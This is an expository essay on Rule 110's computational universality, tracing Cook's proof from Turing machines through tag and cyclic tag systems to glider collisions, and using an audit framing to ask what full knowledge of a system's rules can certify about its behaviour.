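# Rule 110 and the limits of certifying a system by reading its rules

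## Rule 110 and the question of certifying a system by reading its rules

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once, and the same eight-line rule determines each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook, who worked on it in the 1990s as an assistant to the physicist Stephen Wolfram, proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given the right starting row.

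The proof bears on the practical hope that an inspector might vouch for a system's behaviour if given full access to its rules, such as the source code of a program, the wiring of a circuit or the numbers inside a neural network. Rule 110 is a clean case for asking how much such knowledge helps, because the inspector has total access to the rules and can learn them by heart in a minute.

### The eight lines

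Rule 110 belongs to a family of 256 "elementary" cellular automata that, according to MathWorld's *Rule 110*, Wolfram introduced in 1983. A cell and its two neighbours can hold eight combinations of values. A rule assigns a new value, 0 or 1, to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is the rule table of Rule 110:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | New value of the cell | Place value in binary |
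|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 128 |
| 110 | 1 | 64 |
| 101 | 1 | 32 |
| 100 | 0 | 16 |
| 011 | 1 | 8 |
| 010 | 1 | 4 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 000 | 0 | 1 |

The middle column, from top to bottom, is 01101110. In binary, this is 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110, which gives the rule its name.

Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the table into words: a 0 turns into a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 turns into a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. All other cells stay the same. The left neighbour matters only when the cell and its right neighbour are both 1. Without the line 111 → 0, no 1 would disappear, and the 1s would spread to the left.

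The first rows are easy to work out by hand when the starting row has a single 1 and 0s everywhere else. The cell just left of the 1 is at the center of the pattern 001, so it becomes 1. The 1 itself has the pattern 010 and stays 1. The cell on its right has 100 and stays 0, as do all the cells further out, which have 000. The new row is 11, and the same reasoning turns 11 into 111. The line 111 → 0 then applies for the first time, because the patterns from left to right are 001, 011, 111 and 110, which give 1101. The next patterns are 001, 011, 110, 101 and 010, which all give 1, so the row after that is 11111. Its three middle cells have the pattern 111 and become 0 in the following row.

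```
step 0        1
step 1       11
step 2      111
step 3     1101
step 4    11111
step 5   110001
```

Read as binary numbers, these rows are 1, 3, 7, 13, 31 and 49. They match the list for this starting row in Sloane's *A006978 Successive states of the Rule 110 cellular automaton*, which continues with 115, 215, 509 and 775. The first three rows are solid blocks of 1s, but the fourth is not, so someone who guessed from the first three that every row is solid would be wrong. The fifth row is a solid block again, and the sixth is not.

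### Turing machines, universality and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of computation that Alan Turing devised in the 1930s. It has a tape divided into squares that each hold a symbol, a head over one square at a time, and an internal state from a finite list. For each pair of state and symbol, a finite table specifies either that the machine halts or which symbol it writes, which direction the head moves and which state comes next.

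A Turing machine with one state might move right whenever it reads a 1 and halt when it reads a 0. Whether it halts depends on the tape, since the same table will halt if there is a 0 somewhere ahead and run forever if the 1s never end. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines, simple as they are, can compute anything that any algorithm can compute.

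Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can read a description of any other Turing machine and its input from the tape, then reproduce what that machine would do. This is possible because a program is itself a string of symbols. The lecture notes *Turing and Turing Machines* treat every string of 0s and 1s as some program with its data, and add that most of these programs are junk and will crash. More broadly, a system is universal if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given a suitable starting state. Ordinary programming languages qualify if one ignores the limits of memory. Rule 110 also qualifies, though Cook's proof needs a starting row whose left and right sides each repeat a pattern without end. The program and its input both go into that row, and the rule's eight lines stay the same for every program.

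The halting problem is the question whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. No algorithm answers it correctly for all programs, and the reason is short. Suppose that somebody had written such an algorithm, H. It takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly prints "halts" or "runs forever". With H as a component, one could then write a program D as follows:

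- D takes the text of a program and uses H to find out what that program does when its input is its own text.
- If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
- If H prints "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H prints "halts" for this case and stops if H prints "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Turing originally addressed a problem in the foundations of mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, he used his machines to prove that no general method solves every instance of it.

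A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The term applies to the whole family, not to any single question in it. Each particular program either halts or does not, and for many programs it is easy to prove which. The tiny machine above is an example, at least for any tape described as "all 1s" or "a 0 after nine squares".

### From conjecture to theorem

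Wolfram writes in Wolfram Science's *History [of universality in 1D cellular automata]* that by 1985 he had come to suspect Rule 110 was universal. In *Tables of Cellular Automaton Properties*, Wolfram (1986) described the particle-like structures that move through the rule's patterns and wrote that with the right combinations of them "it should be possible to perform universal computation". In 1991 he set out to prove this and gave the details to Cook, who after a few months became increasingly convinced that he would never find a proof. Wolfram insisted that he keep trying. Cook built a computer-aided design system for arranging the structures and found the main elements of the proof in 1994. He filled in many details over the next year, and in 1998 he corrected some mistakes and presented the proof at a Santa Fe Institute conference. Wolfram's company, Wolfram Research, held that the talk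 broke a nondisclosure agreement and obtained a court order that kept the paper out of the proceedings. According to *W110*, an entry in Esolang, a wiki on unusual programming languages, the lawsuit dates from 2000 and later ended. Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* outlined the proof in 2002, and the journal *Complex Systems* published the full paper, Cook's *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, in 2004. In his notes to the book, Wolfram concedes that a few errors may remain among the "excruciatingly elaborate details", though he expected the same methods to repair them. Cook's 2009 paper makes the construction easier to check because it describes the translation from a Turing machine to a starting row in enough detail for a programmer to implement it.

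### The audit

An audit makes the question about inspection exact. The auditor has the whole rule table of Rule 110, a starting row, and a forbidden pattern, which is a block of cells that stands for unsafe behaviour. Because the starting row is infinite, the auditor gets a finite description of it, consisting of a block that repeats forever to the left, a central stretch, and a block that repeats forever to the right. The auditor must say whether the run is safe, meaning that the forbidden pattern never appears.

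Some audits are easy. If the starting row is the single 1 from above and the forbidden pattern is 10001, the auditor applies the rule five times, finds the pattern in 110001, and reports that the run is unsafe. If the pattern had not appeared by then, or even after a million steps, the auditor would not yet have had grounds to report that the run was safe, because that also requires an argument covering every later step.

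For other audits, no method can work in every case. Cook's 2009 algorithm translates any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row from which the block 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the machine halts. If that block is the forbidden pattern, a method that always correctly determined whether it appears would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

This set-up favors the auditor in several ways. The auditor can see the rule table and the starting row, which together fix every cell of every later row. The system has no randomness and no user who might type something unexpected. There is also no dispute about what counts as unsafe, which in practice is often the hardest part to pin down. The auditor may take any finite amount of time to answer.

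In other respects it is more demanding than real inspection. The row is infinite and the run never ends, whereas real machines have finite memory and a limited working life. A method succeeds here only if it works for every starting row, including rows designed to defeat it, but an inspector of one particular system needs an answer only about that system. Whether the difficulty exists is a separate question from how much of it remains when these conditions change.

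### Three things that "transparent" can mean

Rule 110 can correctly be called either perfectly transparent or opaque, because people use "transparent" to mean three different things: knowing each step, being able to predict the outcome, and having a short explanation of the behaviour.

Transparency of mechanism is full knowledge of the rules by which a system goes from one step to the next. The auditor of Rule 110 has this knowledge, and can use it to work out the next row from any row and to check whether a claimed record of a run is genuine.

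Predicting the outcome means answering questions about later rows, preferably without computing all the rows in between. In *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, Wolfram (1984) tentatively sorted one-dimensional cellular automata into four classes, partly by how predictable they are. In class 1, almost every starting row eventually becomes uniform. In class 2, a cell's later value depends only on a limited stretch of the starting row. In class 3, it depends on an ever-growing stretch, though Wolfram conjectured that a simple algorithm might still give the answer. For class 4, he saw no effective way to predict the outcome except by simulating the automaton step by step.

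Wolfram also wrote in that paper that very little about an automaton's behaviour follows directly from simple properties of its rule, and the way he classified Rule 110 supports this. In 1984 he reported that the patterns of all the elementary automata fell into classes 1, 2 and 3, but two years later his tables gave Rule 110 as the example of class 4. He may have missed its class 4 behaviour at first because the early work concentrated on rules that treat left and right alike, which Rule 110 does not (001 gives 1 but 100 gives 0). Pictures of the rule in action led to the new classification. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram writes that universality seems "at first quite absurd" to someone looking only at the rule's eight cases, but much less so once they see what the rule produces.

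*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes a stronger claim about the obstacle to prediction. It uses Rule 110 to argue that eight simple rules can prevent shortcuts, so that finding a cell's state at row N requires going through the rows in sequence. This does not follow from universality alone, which rules out a general method for answering questions about the whole unlimited future. An auditor can always find the answer to a question about row N, but how fast they can do so needs a separate proof.

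A short explanation is a description of what the system is doing that is much briefer than the record of the run, such as "this row is testing whole numbers one after another and will halt if it finds one with a certain property". An auditor can be sure that this explanation is correct without being able to predict whether the search will ever succeed. Conversely, anyone with a computer can find the value of a given cell after ten thousand steps without knowing why the cell has that value.

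Knowing a system's mechanism also doesn't guarantee a short explanation of its behavior, as a recent construction shows. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) assigns three elementary rules to the cells of a row in turn: rule 36 to the first cell, rule 37 to the second, rule 5 to the third, then rule 36 again. Each rule, used alone, soon settles into a frozen or oscillating pattern, and each treats a cell's left and right neighbors alike. Yet if the block 100 stands for 0 and the block 000 stands for 1, three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of Rule 110 exactly. For instance, a row of all 1s becomes a row of 000 blocks, which turn into 011, then 100, then 100 again. That block stands for 0, which is the output Rule 110 gives for 111.

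An inspector who studied the three rules one at a time would find each of them harmless and easy to predict. Even knowing how the rules were arranged, the inspector would have to discover the code to learn the most useful fact about the system, that it is Rule 110 written in blocks of three. The code in Cook's starting rows is far more elaborate and conceals an entire program.

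## Reducing any computer program to a cyclic tag system

Cook converted Turing machines into starting rows of Rule 110 through two intermediate systems. A Turing machine depends on a head that moves back and forth and changes state, and Rule 110 has no obvious counterpart to this head. Rule 110 does have gliders, small patterns that travel through the row and collide. For his proof, Cook invented the cyclic tag system, a very simple computer that streams of gliders could imitate, and linked it to Turing machines through an older device, the tag system. The full chain runs from Turing machine to tag system to cyclic tag system to Rule 110. The first two steps involve only strings of symbols, and small cases fit on a sheet of paper.

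### What it means for one system to simulate another

Each link in the chain is a claim that one system simulates another. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) defines simulation with three functions. An encoder translates a state of the simulated system into a state of the simulating one. A delay function gives the number of steps the simulating system needs to reproduce one step of the simulated system. A decoder translates the result back. In Noronha's mixture of three rules, for example, the encoder turns each cell into a block of three, the delay is always three steps, and the decoder turns the blocks back into single cells.

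Let E be the encoder, D the decoder, T one step of the simulated system, and G the run of steps that the delay function prescribes. The simulation is correct if D(Gⁿ(E(c))) = Tⁿ(c) for every starting state c and every number of steps n.

This equation alone is too easy to satisfy, because even automata that compute nothing of interest can satisfy it. Cotler and colleagues describe one that only shifts its row one cell to the left at each step. If the encoder works out the whole future of a universal Turing machine in advance and writes the successive tapes side by side in the starting row, the shifting brings each tape in turn to the place where the decoder looks. Another of their automata leaves the original tape unchanged and adds a 1 to a tally at each step. Its decoder counts the 1s and runs the universal machine for that many steps itself.

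Cotler and colleagues exclude such tricks by limiting how long the encoder and decoder may run relative to the length of the tape they translate. For Rule 110, they show that polynomial time is enough, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. So the open-ended part of the computation takes place in the row rather than in its preparation.

They also proved that simulations can be combined. If B simulates A and C simulates B, then C simulates A. The combined simulation applies the two encoders in order, runs C, and then applies the two decoders in reverse order. A proof can therefore treat each simulation in the chain separately.

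### Tag systems

The logician Emil Post introduced tag systems in the 1940s. A tag system has a tape of symbols, a rule for each symbol that gives a string to add, and a deletion number. If the deletion number is 2, each step looks up the rule for the first symbol on the tape, deletes the first two symbols, and adds that rule's string to the end of the tape. The second deleted symbol has no effect on what the system adds.

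Cook mentions a tag system by Liesbeth De Mol that has only three rules. With a, b and c as its symbols, they are a → bc, b → a and c → aaa. Starting from three or four copies of a, it runs as follows:

```
aaa  → abc  → cbc  → caaa → aaaaa
aaaa → aabc → bcbc → bca  → aa
```

The system has turned three into five and four into two. In general, it halves an even number n and turns an odd n into (3n + 1)/2. This is the operation in the well-known "3x + 1 problem", the question of whether repeating it always leads to 1.

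If the number of a's is even, deleting them in pairs uses them up exactly, and the system then reads every b and skips every c. If the number is odd, the system deletes the last a together with a b, so it then reads every c and skips every b. Whether the number was odd or even is therefore stored entirely in the phase of the reader relative to the tape, although none of the three rules refers to odd or even numbers. Tag systems can store almost no information in any other way.

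### Cyclic tag systems

A cyclic tag system has two symbols, Y and N, and its program is a list of strings called appendants. At each step it deletes the first symbol on the tape. If that symbol was Y, it adds the current appendant to the end of the tape, and if it was N, it adds nothing. Either way, it moves on to the next appendant, and after the last one it returns to the first.

An example from Carney's *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2019) has the appendants YNY, YYN and YN, and the tape YY:

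| Step | Current appendant | Symbol deleted | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YNY | Y | YYNY |
| 2 | YYN | Y | YNYYYN |
| 3 | YN | Y | NYYYNYN |
| 4 | YNY | N | YYYNYN |
| 5 | YYN | Y | YYNYNYYN |

At step 4 the system reaches YNY again, but the symbol it deletes is N, so it appends nothing. The system halts if the tape ever becomes empty.

Some of these systems are easy to predict. *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110* (Martínez, Adamatzky and McIntosh, 2016) traces one with the appendants YY and YN and the tape Y. After two steps the tape is YYN, after four more it is YYNYN, and after six more it is YYNYNYN. Each of these tapes is a Y followed by YN pairs, with one more pair than the last. The pattern continues forever, so the tape never empties, because the Y in each pair meets the appendant YN and so replaces its own pair, while the Y at the front leads to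 one extra pair. Other short lists show no such regularity. One of Cook's examples has four appendants, two of them empty. Apart from the lengths of the runs of Y and N, it behaves like a system that looks random when graphed over a million steps.

### From a Turing machine to a tag system

John Cocke and Marvin Minsky showed in 1964 how a tag system with deletion number 2 can simulate any Turing machine. *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* (Woods and Neary, 2006) explains that the method treats the tape on each side of the head as a number. Suppose the tape reads 110101, with the head on the third square. To the left of the head is 11, which is 3 in binary. To the right is 101, which is read from the far end towards the head and gives 5.

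If the machine now writes a 1 and moves right, the new symbol joins the left side, whose number becomes 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. On the right side, 5 divided by 2 gives 2 with remainder 1. The remainder is the symbol now under the head, and 2 represents the squares still to its right. A move to the left works the same way with the sides exchanged. Every step of the Turing machine therefore requires only doubling one number, halving another, and testing whether a number is odd.

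A tag system can do all of this if it represents each number *n* as *n* copies of a symbol. To double the number, a rule adds twice as many symbols as each step deletes, and to halve it, a rule adds half as many. The test for oddness uses the phase, as in De Mol's system. The machine's internal state is part of every symbol, so each state needs its own set of symbols.

Cook's version works for tapes with any number of symbols. For a Turing machine with m states and t tape symbols, it deletes t + 2 symbols at each step and needs an alphabet of 4m + 3m(t + 2) symbols, or 32 for a machine with two states and two tape symbols. When the Turing machine halts, the tag system reaches rules that add nothing, so it stops adding symbols. In Rule 110, this eventually causes the collision that produces the forbidden pattern from the audit.

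### From a tag system to a cyclic tag system

The next conversion has to encode many symbols using only Y and N. Each symbol becomes a block with one position for every symbol in the alphabet, all Ns except for a single Y whose position identifies the symbol. For De Mol's three symbols, a becomes YNN, b becomes NYN and c becomes NNY.

The first three appendants are the strings that the rules add, in the same code and order. a adds bc, which becomes NYNNNY, b adds a, which becomes YNN, and c adds aaa, which becomes YNNYNNYNN. The last three appendants are empty, so that the second symbol, which the tag system deletes at each step without reading, adds nothing.

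The tape aaa becomes YNNYNNYNN. The first Y meets the appendant for a, so the system adds NYNNNY, and the two Ns after it make the system skip the next two appendants. The second block then meets the three empty appendants, so its Y adds nothing. After six steps the tape is YNNNYNNNY, which encodes abc, the tape that the tag system produced in one step. The conversion works because the system reads the Y in each block when the matching appendant is current.

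Rule 110 can run a cyclic tag system only if every appendant that might be skipped has a length that is a multiple of six, counting an empty one as zero. Cook derives this from the timing of glider collisions, some of which work correctly only if the skipped appendant's length is even, and others only if it is a multiple of three. Any cyclic tag system can be padded to meet the condition by inserting five Ns after every symbol, on the tape and in the appendants, and five empty appendants after every appendant in the list. In an example from Cotler and colleagues, the tape Y becomes YNNNNN, and the list Y, N becomes YNNNNN, five empty appendants, NNNNNN and five more empty ones. Each original symbol is still paired with its original appendant, and the extra Ns only use up the extra turns, so the padded system takes six steps for each step of the original.

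When starting from a tag system, it is simpler to pad the alphabet with up to five unused symbols so that its size is a multiple of six, because every block then has a suitable length. For the machine with two states and two tape symbols, the alphabet grows from 32 symbols to 36, and the cyclic tag system has 4 × 36 = 144 appendants, most of them empty.

Wolfram, in *Tag systems [for rule 110]*, also requires the system to add at least one block during each full pass through the list. Cook's conversion from a Turing machine ensures this until the machine halts.

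### Why the older route is exponentially slow

The Cocke–Minsky conversion writes numbers in unary, with one symbol for each unit. Fifty squares of binary tape can represent a number around 10¹⁵, so the tag system may need that many symbols, and it has to go through all of them to simulate one step of the Turing machine. In *Small universal Turing machines*, Neary (2008) estimates that simulating t steps this way takes time on the order of t × 2ᵗ. The later conversions add only a constant factor, so Rule 110 also took exponential time.

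Cook says unary is needed because of what he calls the "geometry problem", which is that a tag system has almost no access to the order of the symbols on its tape. Suppose the digits 1011 were written directly on the tape and the system had to change only the 1 next to the head. A symbol has the same rule wherever it is, so nothing would distinguish that 1 from the others. A Turing machine can store the symbol it has just read and use it at the next step, but a tag system has only its phase, a small amount of memory that has to last for an entire pass over the tape. Unary numbers avoid the problem because they depend only on how many symbols there are, not on their order.

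### Repeated halving

In 2006, Neary and Woods's *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* reduced the exponential slowdown to a polynomial one by replacing the tag system with a clockwise Turing machine, which has a circular tape and a head that moves in only one direction. To simulate a move to the left, the head goes once around the circle and shifts every symbol one place clockwise. This is slower than moving left directly, but it lets the machine read its tape in the same circular order as a cyclic tag system, which deletes symbols at the front and adds symbols at the end.

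The system must still single out the next symbol on the tape. If there are eight candidates, numbered in order, the first round marks every second one as eliminated and leaves 1, 3, 5 and 7. The second round leaves 1 and 5, and the third leaves only 1, the symbol that the head has to read. A tape of a million symbols needs about twenty rounds. To detect when the search is over, the system keeps a group of counter symbols on the tape. Their number starts as a power of two at least as large as the number of candidates, and each round halves it. The number first becomes odd when a single counter symbol is left, and the system then changes phase.

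The marking also depends on phase. In Neary's later version, each counter symbol has a code exactly half as long as the list of appendants, so successive counter symbols use the first and second halves of the list in turn. The appendants in one half add a marked copy, and those in the other add an unmarked one. In the last stage, the codes for the machine's internal states have different lengths, so each state leaves the list at a different place. The symbol and the state together then determine which appendant the Y in the isolated symbol selects, and that appendant contains the new symbol and state.

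A Turing machine that runs for t steps uses at most about t squares of tape, so the clockwise machine needs on the order of t² steps. The cyclic tag system simulates each of these in about log t rounds over a tape of length about t, for a total of about t³ log t steps. Neary later removed the clockwise machine from the chain and lowered the total to t² log t. For t = 100, ignoring constant factors, the old estimate is about 10³² steps and the new one about 66,000.

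Woods and Neary extended the result to ordinary tag systems with deletion number 2, which can simulate a Turing machine in about t⁴(log t)² steps. The exponential slowdown in earlier simulations by the smallest universal machines came from the unary code, although for forty years it had seemed plausible that the machines had to be that slow. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a program hidden in a starting row of Rule 110 would run too slowly to matter. The polynomial bound also leads to a theorem about how hard it is to predict Rule 110 a limited number of steps ahead.

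## Running a cyclic tag system inside Rule 110

The last step of Cook's proof turns the Ys and Ns of a cyclic tag system into gliders. Neither the gliders nor the patterned background in which they move appears in the rule table. Researchers found both by running the rule and studying the pictures.

### Ether and gliders

The background in Cook's construction, which he calls the ether, is the 14-cell block 11111000100110 repeated without end. One update turns each block into 10001001101111, which gives the same endless row shifted four cells to the left. After seven updates the row has shifted 28 cells, exactly two blocks, so it matches the starting row. When the rows are stacked in order, a small triangle of 0s appears below each run of five 1s, three cells wide at the top, then two, then one. These triangles form a regular lattice, and researchers measure distances by counting them.

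A glider is a disturbance in the ether that keeps returning to the same shape as it travels. The simplest one, A, appears when the six cells 111110 stand between two blocks of ether:

```
step 0   1111100010011011111011111000100110
                       ^^^^^^
step 1   1000100110111110001110001001101111
step 2   1001101111100010011010011011111000
step 3   1011111000100110111110111110001001
                         ^^^^^^
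```

After three steps, the same six-cell pattern appears two cells further right, with ordinary ether on both sides. Anyone can check this by applying the eight lines of the rule table, although each line covers only three cells.

Martínez and colleagues list the known gliders with their speeds. Cook's machine mainly uses three of them. The A glider moves two cells to the right every three steps. C₂ stays in place and repeats every seven steps. Ē (pronounced "E-bar") moves eight cells to the left every 30 steps.

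Researchers expanded the catalogue of gliders by observation. According to *Elemental Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, an overview of research on the rule, Doug Lind compiled an early list of thirteen gliders, and Cook's later list added several more. Cook's list also includes a glider gun, a structure that keeps emitting new gliders.

When two gliders meet, they may pass through each other, destroy each other or turn into different gliders. Cook had to find collisions that could serve as the parts of a computer.

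### The parts of the machine

The starting row has three regions. The middle holds the tape of the cyclic tag system in reverse order, so the first symbol is at the right end. The right side holds the list of appendants, repeated forever and moving left towards the tape. The left side holds a regular supply of gliders moving right, which Wolfram Science's *Initial conditions [for rule 110]* compares to "clock pulses".

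| Part | Made of | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Tape data | Four C₂ gliders | Store one Y or N on the tape |
| Table data | Twelve Ē gliders | Store one Y or N of an appendant |
| Leader | A cluster of gliders moving left | Comes before each appendant and hits the first symbol on the tape |
| Acceptor | A-type gliders | Turns table data into moving data |
| Rejector | A-type gliders | Destroys table data |
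| Moving data | Four Ē gliders | Carry one Y or N across the tape |
| Ossifier | Four A gliders packed together | Turns one Ē of moving data into a C₂ |
| Invisibles | Two Ē gliders | By-products of each reading, which must leave without hitting anything harmful |

On the tape, a Y and an N each consist of four C₂ gliders and differ only in the width of the middle gap. Martínez and colleagues measure the three gaps as 9, 9 and 7 triangles wide for a Y, and 9, 5 and 7 for an N. In moving data, the gaps are 27, 21 and 27 for a Y, and 27, 27 and 27 for an N, so again only the middle gap differs.

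### What happens to a Y and to an N

When the first symbol on the tape is a Y, the leader of the current appendant hits the Y's four C₂ gliders and destroys them, which deletes the symbol. The collision leaves an acceptor and two invisibles. The appendant's table data follow the leader and hit the acceptor, which reduces the twelve Ē gliders of each symbol to four. These four are now moving data and cross the rest of the tape without changing its symbols.

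They meet the ossifiers on the far side. Each ossifier turns one Ē into a stationary C₂ and disappears, so adding one symbol to the tape takes four ossifiers, and adding a six-symbol appendant takes 24. Meanwhile, the acceptor has reached the leader of the next appendant. Their collision puts the leader into the form it needs to hit the next tape symbol, which Cook calls preparing the leader.

If the first symbol is an N, the leader destroys it in the same way, but the different spacing of the C₂ gliders produces a rejector instead of an acceptor. The rejector erases the appendant's table data and then prepares the next leader. Two invisibles cross the tape and the ossifiers, and nothing is added to the end of the tape. The tape is now one symbol shorter and the next appendant is current, as the cyclic tag system requires.

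The machine is large relative to the computation it performs. Martínez and colleagues ran the cyclic tag system with appendants YY and YN, starting from the tape Y. To produce the string YYYNYYY and a separator, they needed a row of 56,240 cells run for 57,400 steps, which amounts to more than three billion cell values.

### Why only the remainder matters

The result of a collision between two gliders depends on how they line up when they touch. They can line up in only a few ways, because each glider repeats its shape and fits the lattice of the ether.

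When an Ē approaches a C₂, Cook measures the gap by counting the vertical columns of triangles between them. The columns are two cells apart, and an Ē moves eight cells in its 30-step cycle, so it crosses four columns per cycle. If the gap is four columns wider, the Ē goes through one more cycle before the same collision occurs. The result therefore depends only on the gap modulo 4, which is the remainder when the gap is divided by 4. The Ē and the C₂ cross for one of the four remainders.

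The gap between an Ē and an A matters modulo 6. Cook measures it in diagonal rows of triangles parallel to the A's path. One of these rows passes any given cell every seven steps. In one cycle the Ē takes 30 steps to move eight cells left, and an A takes 12 steps to move eight cells right. The total is 42 steps, or six rows.

When an Ē meets an ossifier, one of the six remainders lets the Ē pass through, which is why such gliders are called "invisibles". Three of the others turn the Ē into a C₂, but only one of those three works in the construction. The same kind of glider can therefore be a new tape symbol in transit or harmless debris, depending only on its distance from its neighbours.

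### Checking infinitely many collisions

A computation that never halts involves infinitely many collisions, and a single wrong one could corrupt everything after it. Cook handles them by induction. A region of plain ether lies between each collision and the earlier ones that produced its gliders. If the earlier collisions around that region went correctly, the distances along its edges are known, and adding them up gives the spacing of the new collision. The proof must then show that every kind of region that can occur leads to the right remainder.

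The number of kinds is small, because the clusters of gliders meet in only five ways:

- Ossifiers hit moving data or invisibles.
- Tape data cross moving data or invisibles.
- A tape symbol meets a prepared leader.
- An acceptor or rejector meets table data.
- An acceptor or rejector meets the next leader.

When several Ē gliders cross several C₂ gliders, each crossing shifts every glider of one kind by the same amount, so the spacing within each group does not change. If the first crossings go correctly, the others do too. Cook can therefore measure a glider's spacing where it forms and ignore the tape symbols it crosses afterward.

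The same arithmetic lies behind the multiple-of-six rule for appendants that the system might skip. Suppose that a rejector destroys an appendant of c symbols. Each symbol's table data consist of two components, so there are 2c − 1 gaps between neighbouring components. The invisibles from the next reading pass through the ossifiers only if

4 + 1 + 5(2c − 1) + 2 + 5 + 5

is a multiple of 6. The sum simplifies to 10c + 12, so c must be a multiple of 3. The next leader also has to hit its tape symbol at the right remainder modulo 4. Here the distances add up to 6c + 1, which has to leave a remainder of 1, so c must also be even.

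A second proof, in Richard's *Rule 110: Universality and Catenations* (2008), reaches the same restriction by a different method. It describes the machine as a diagram in which lines represent 18 gliders and points represent 23 collisions. An earlier theorem by Nicolas Ollinger and Richard shows that an algorithm can find every set of spacings that turns such a finite diagram into a real run of the automaton. Richard found that each erased symbol causes a small shift that nothing directly corrects, and that the shifts become manageable when the number of symbols is a multiple of six. This agreement makes a possible slip in Cook's hand calculations less worrying, but Richard uses the same basic design, so the second proof does not test that design against an alternative.

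### The halting block

If an ossifier reaches the tape before it meets any moving data, it hits a tape symbol and the computation breaks down. Cook prevents this by leaving a long stretch of ether between one group of four ossifiers and the next. Its length depends on the list of appendants. Cotler and colleagues give it as 76 blocks of ether for every Y in the list, 80 for every N, 60 for every nonempty appendant and 43 for every empty one. For the list YYYYYY, empty, NNNNNN, empty, this comes to 1,142 blocks.

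A gap of fixed length is enough because a cyclic tag system converted from a Turing machine adds to its tape on every pass through the list until the machine halts. After that, the leaders keep deleting symbols from one end of the tape, no moving data come out at the other end, and an ossifier eventually hits a tape symbol.

Cook uses this breakdown as the signal for halting. The collision produces a glider called F, which occurs nowhere else in the construction. The block 01101001101000 is among the shortest that first appear in this collision, so it appears in the run if and only if the Turing machine halts. An observer who could watch only one cell could look for the sequence 1101010101111111 over time, because some cell goes through these values if and only if the machine halts.

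### Two infinite supplies

Reading a symbol uses up a leader and an appendant from the right, and adding a new symbol uses up four ossifiers from the left. Richard notes that the collisions only erase gliders and never create a surplus, so the machine needs a constant supply of new gliders. Both sides of the starting row must therefore go on forever, each with its own repeating pattern.

*About Strongly Universal Cellular Automata* (2013) calls this weak universality and names Rule 110 as its most notable case. Strong universality requires a finite pattern on an otherwise blank row. According to Esolang, it is not known whether Rule 110 can do this. A finite pattern on a row of 0s has a right-hand edge that never moves, because the last 1 is the middle cell of 010 or 110 and stays 1, while the cell after it is the middle cell of 100 and stays 0. Nothing can arrive from the right, so the pattern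 would have to make its own leaders and appendants. The glider gun shows that Rule 110 can produce gliders endlessly, but producing all the right ones at the right distances is a much stronger requirement.

Many researchers stopped restricting the definition of universality to finite patterns, a restriction under which one could deny that Rule 110 is universal. *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (2025) explains why. Roger Banks built a two-state automaton on a square grid that can simulate other cellular automata, but Edgar Codd proved that no automaton of that type is universal on finite patterns. The restricted definition would therefore exclude a system with obvious computing power.

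Cook's infinite sides also contain only a finite amount of information. For a given universal cyclic tag system, both sides are the same for every computation, and only the finite middle changes. The sides then work like a processor that never runs out of power, and the middle holds its program.

Cook also converted the starting rows back into tapes for very small Turing machines, one of which has only two states and five symbols. Such a machine only has to apply Rule 110 to a growing stretch of tape. Its table of rules is tiny, but the conversions make the program on the tape much larger, moving the complexity from the rules into the starting state.

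### What the encoder and decoder may do

An infinite starting row could contain the results of a computation that somebody had already carried out. The automaton that just shifts its row to the left looked universal only because its encoder had written out all the future tapes in advance. *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* gives a more extreme example, the identity automaton, which never changes a cell. It would also count as universal if the starting row could list every possible output.

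To block both tricks, Cotler and colleagues add a condition to their time limit: the encoder must choose the infinite sides from a finite list of regular patterns fixed beforehand. An endless series of different tapes fits neither in a repeating pattern nor in the finite middle, so the shift automaton cannot deliver one to the decoder.

Cook's translation meets these conditions. Converting the tape of a cyclic tag system into the middle of a Rule 110 row takes time proportional to the tape's length, since each symbol becomes a cluster of fixed size. Converting from a Turing machine is harder because the older route through tag systems can produce an exponentially long tape. In 2009 Cook described how to avoid this by adding states to the Turing machine so that it writes its own input first. With a similar trick for the rules, his whole translation takes polynomial time.

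He had not specified how or when to read out an answer. Cotler and colleagues added both in 2025. Their delay function runs Rule 110 until the next leader is less than 300 cells from the next tape symbol. Part of the tape may still be travelling as moving data then, so the decoder runs the rule a little further, until the ossifiers have turned all the moving data into tape data. It then matches each group of four gliders to a Y or an N, reading from a window that moves left with the leaders at four cells every 15 steps.

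The decoder thus does some of Rule 110's work itself. It needs only on the order of n² operations for a tape of n symbols, however long the computation has been running, so the resemblance to the old trick is limited. With the conversions from a Turing machine included, the encoder, decoder and delay function all run in polynomial time and use memory proportional to the length of the tape.

### How Cook found the construction, and what went wrong

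Cook knew the complete rule from the first day, but Wolfram writes that it took several years to develop the necessary ideas and tools. He explains that it is very hard to see how structures that merely happen to occur in an automaton could be assembled into useful components. Cook had to find uses for the structures Rule 110 already had, instead of designing parts for a purpose as an engineer can.

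Cook was convinced early on that there would never be a proof. He was wrong, even though he knew the whole rule, had studied it closely for months and had an employer who expected the opposite result. For anyone who inspects systems, this mistake is the most instructive part of the story. The account comes from Wolfram, who was in a legal dispute with Cook over the proof. In 2009, Cook disputed another statement on the same page of Wolfram's book but did not contradict this one.

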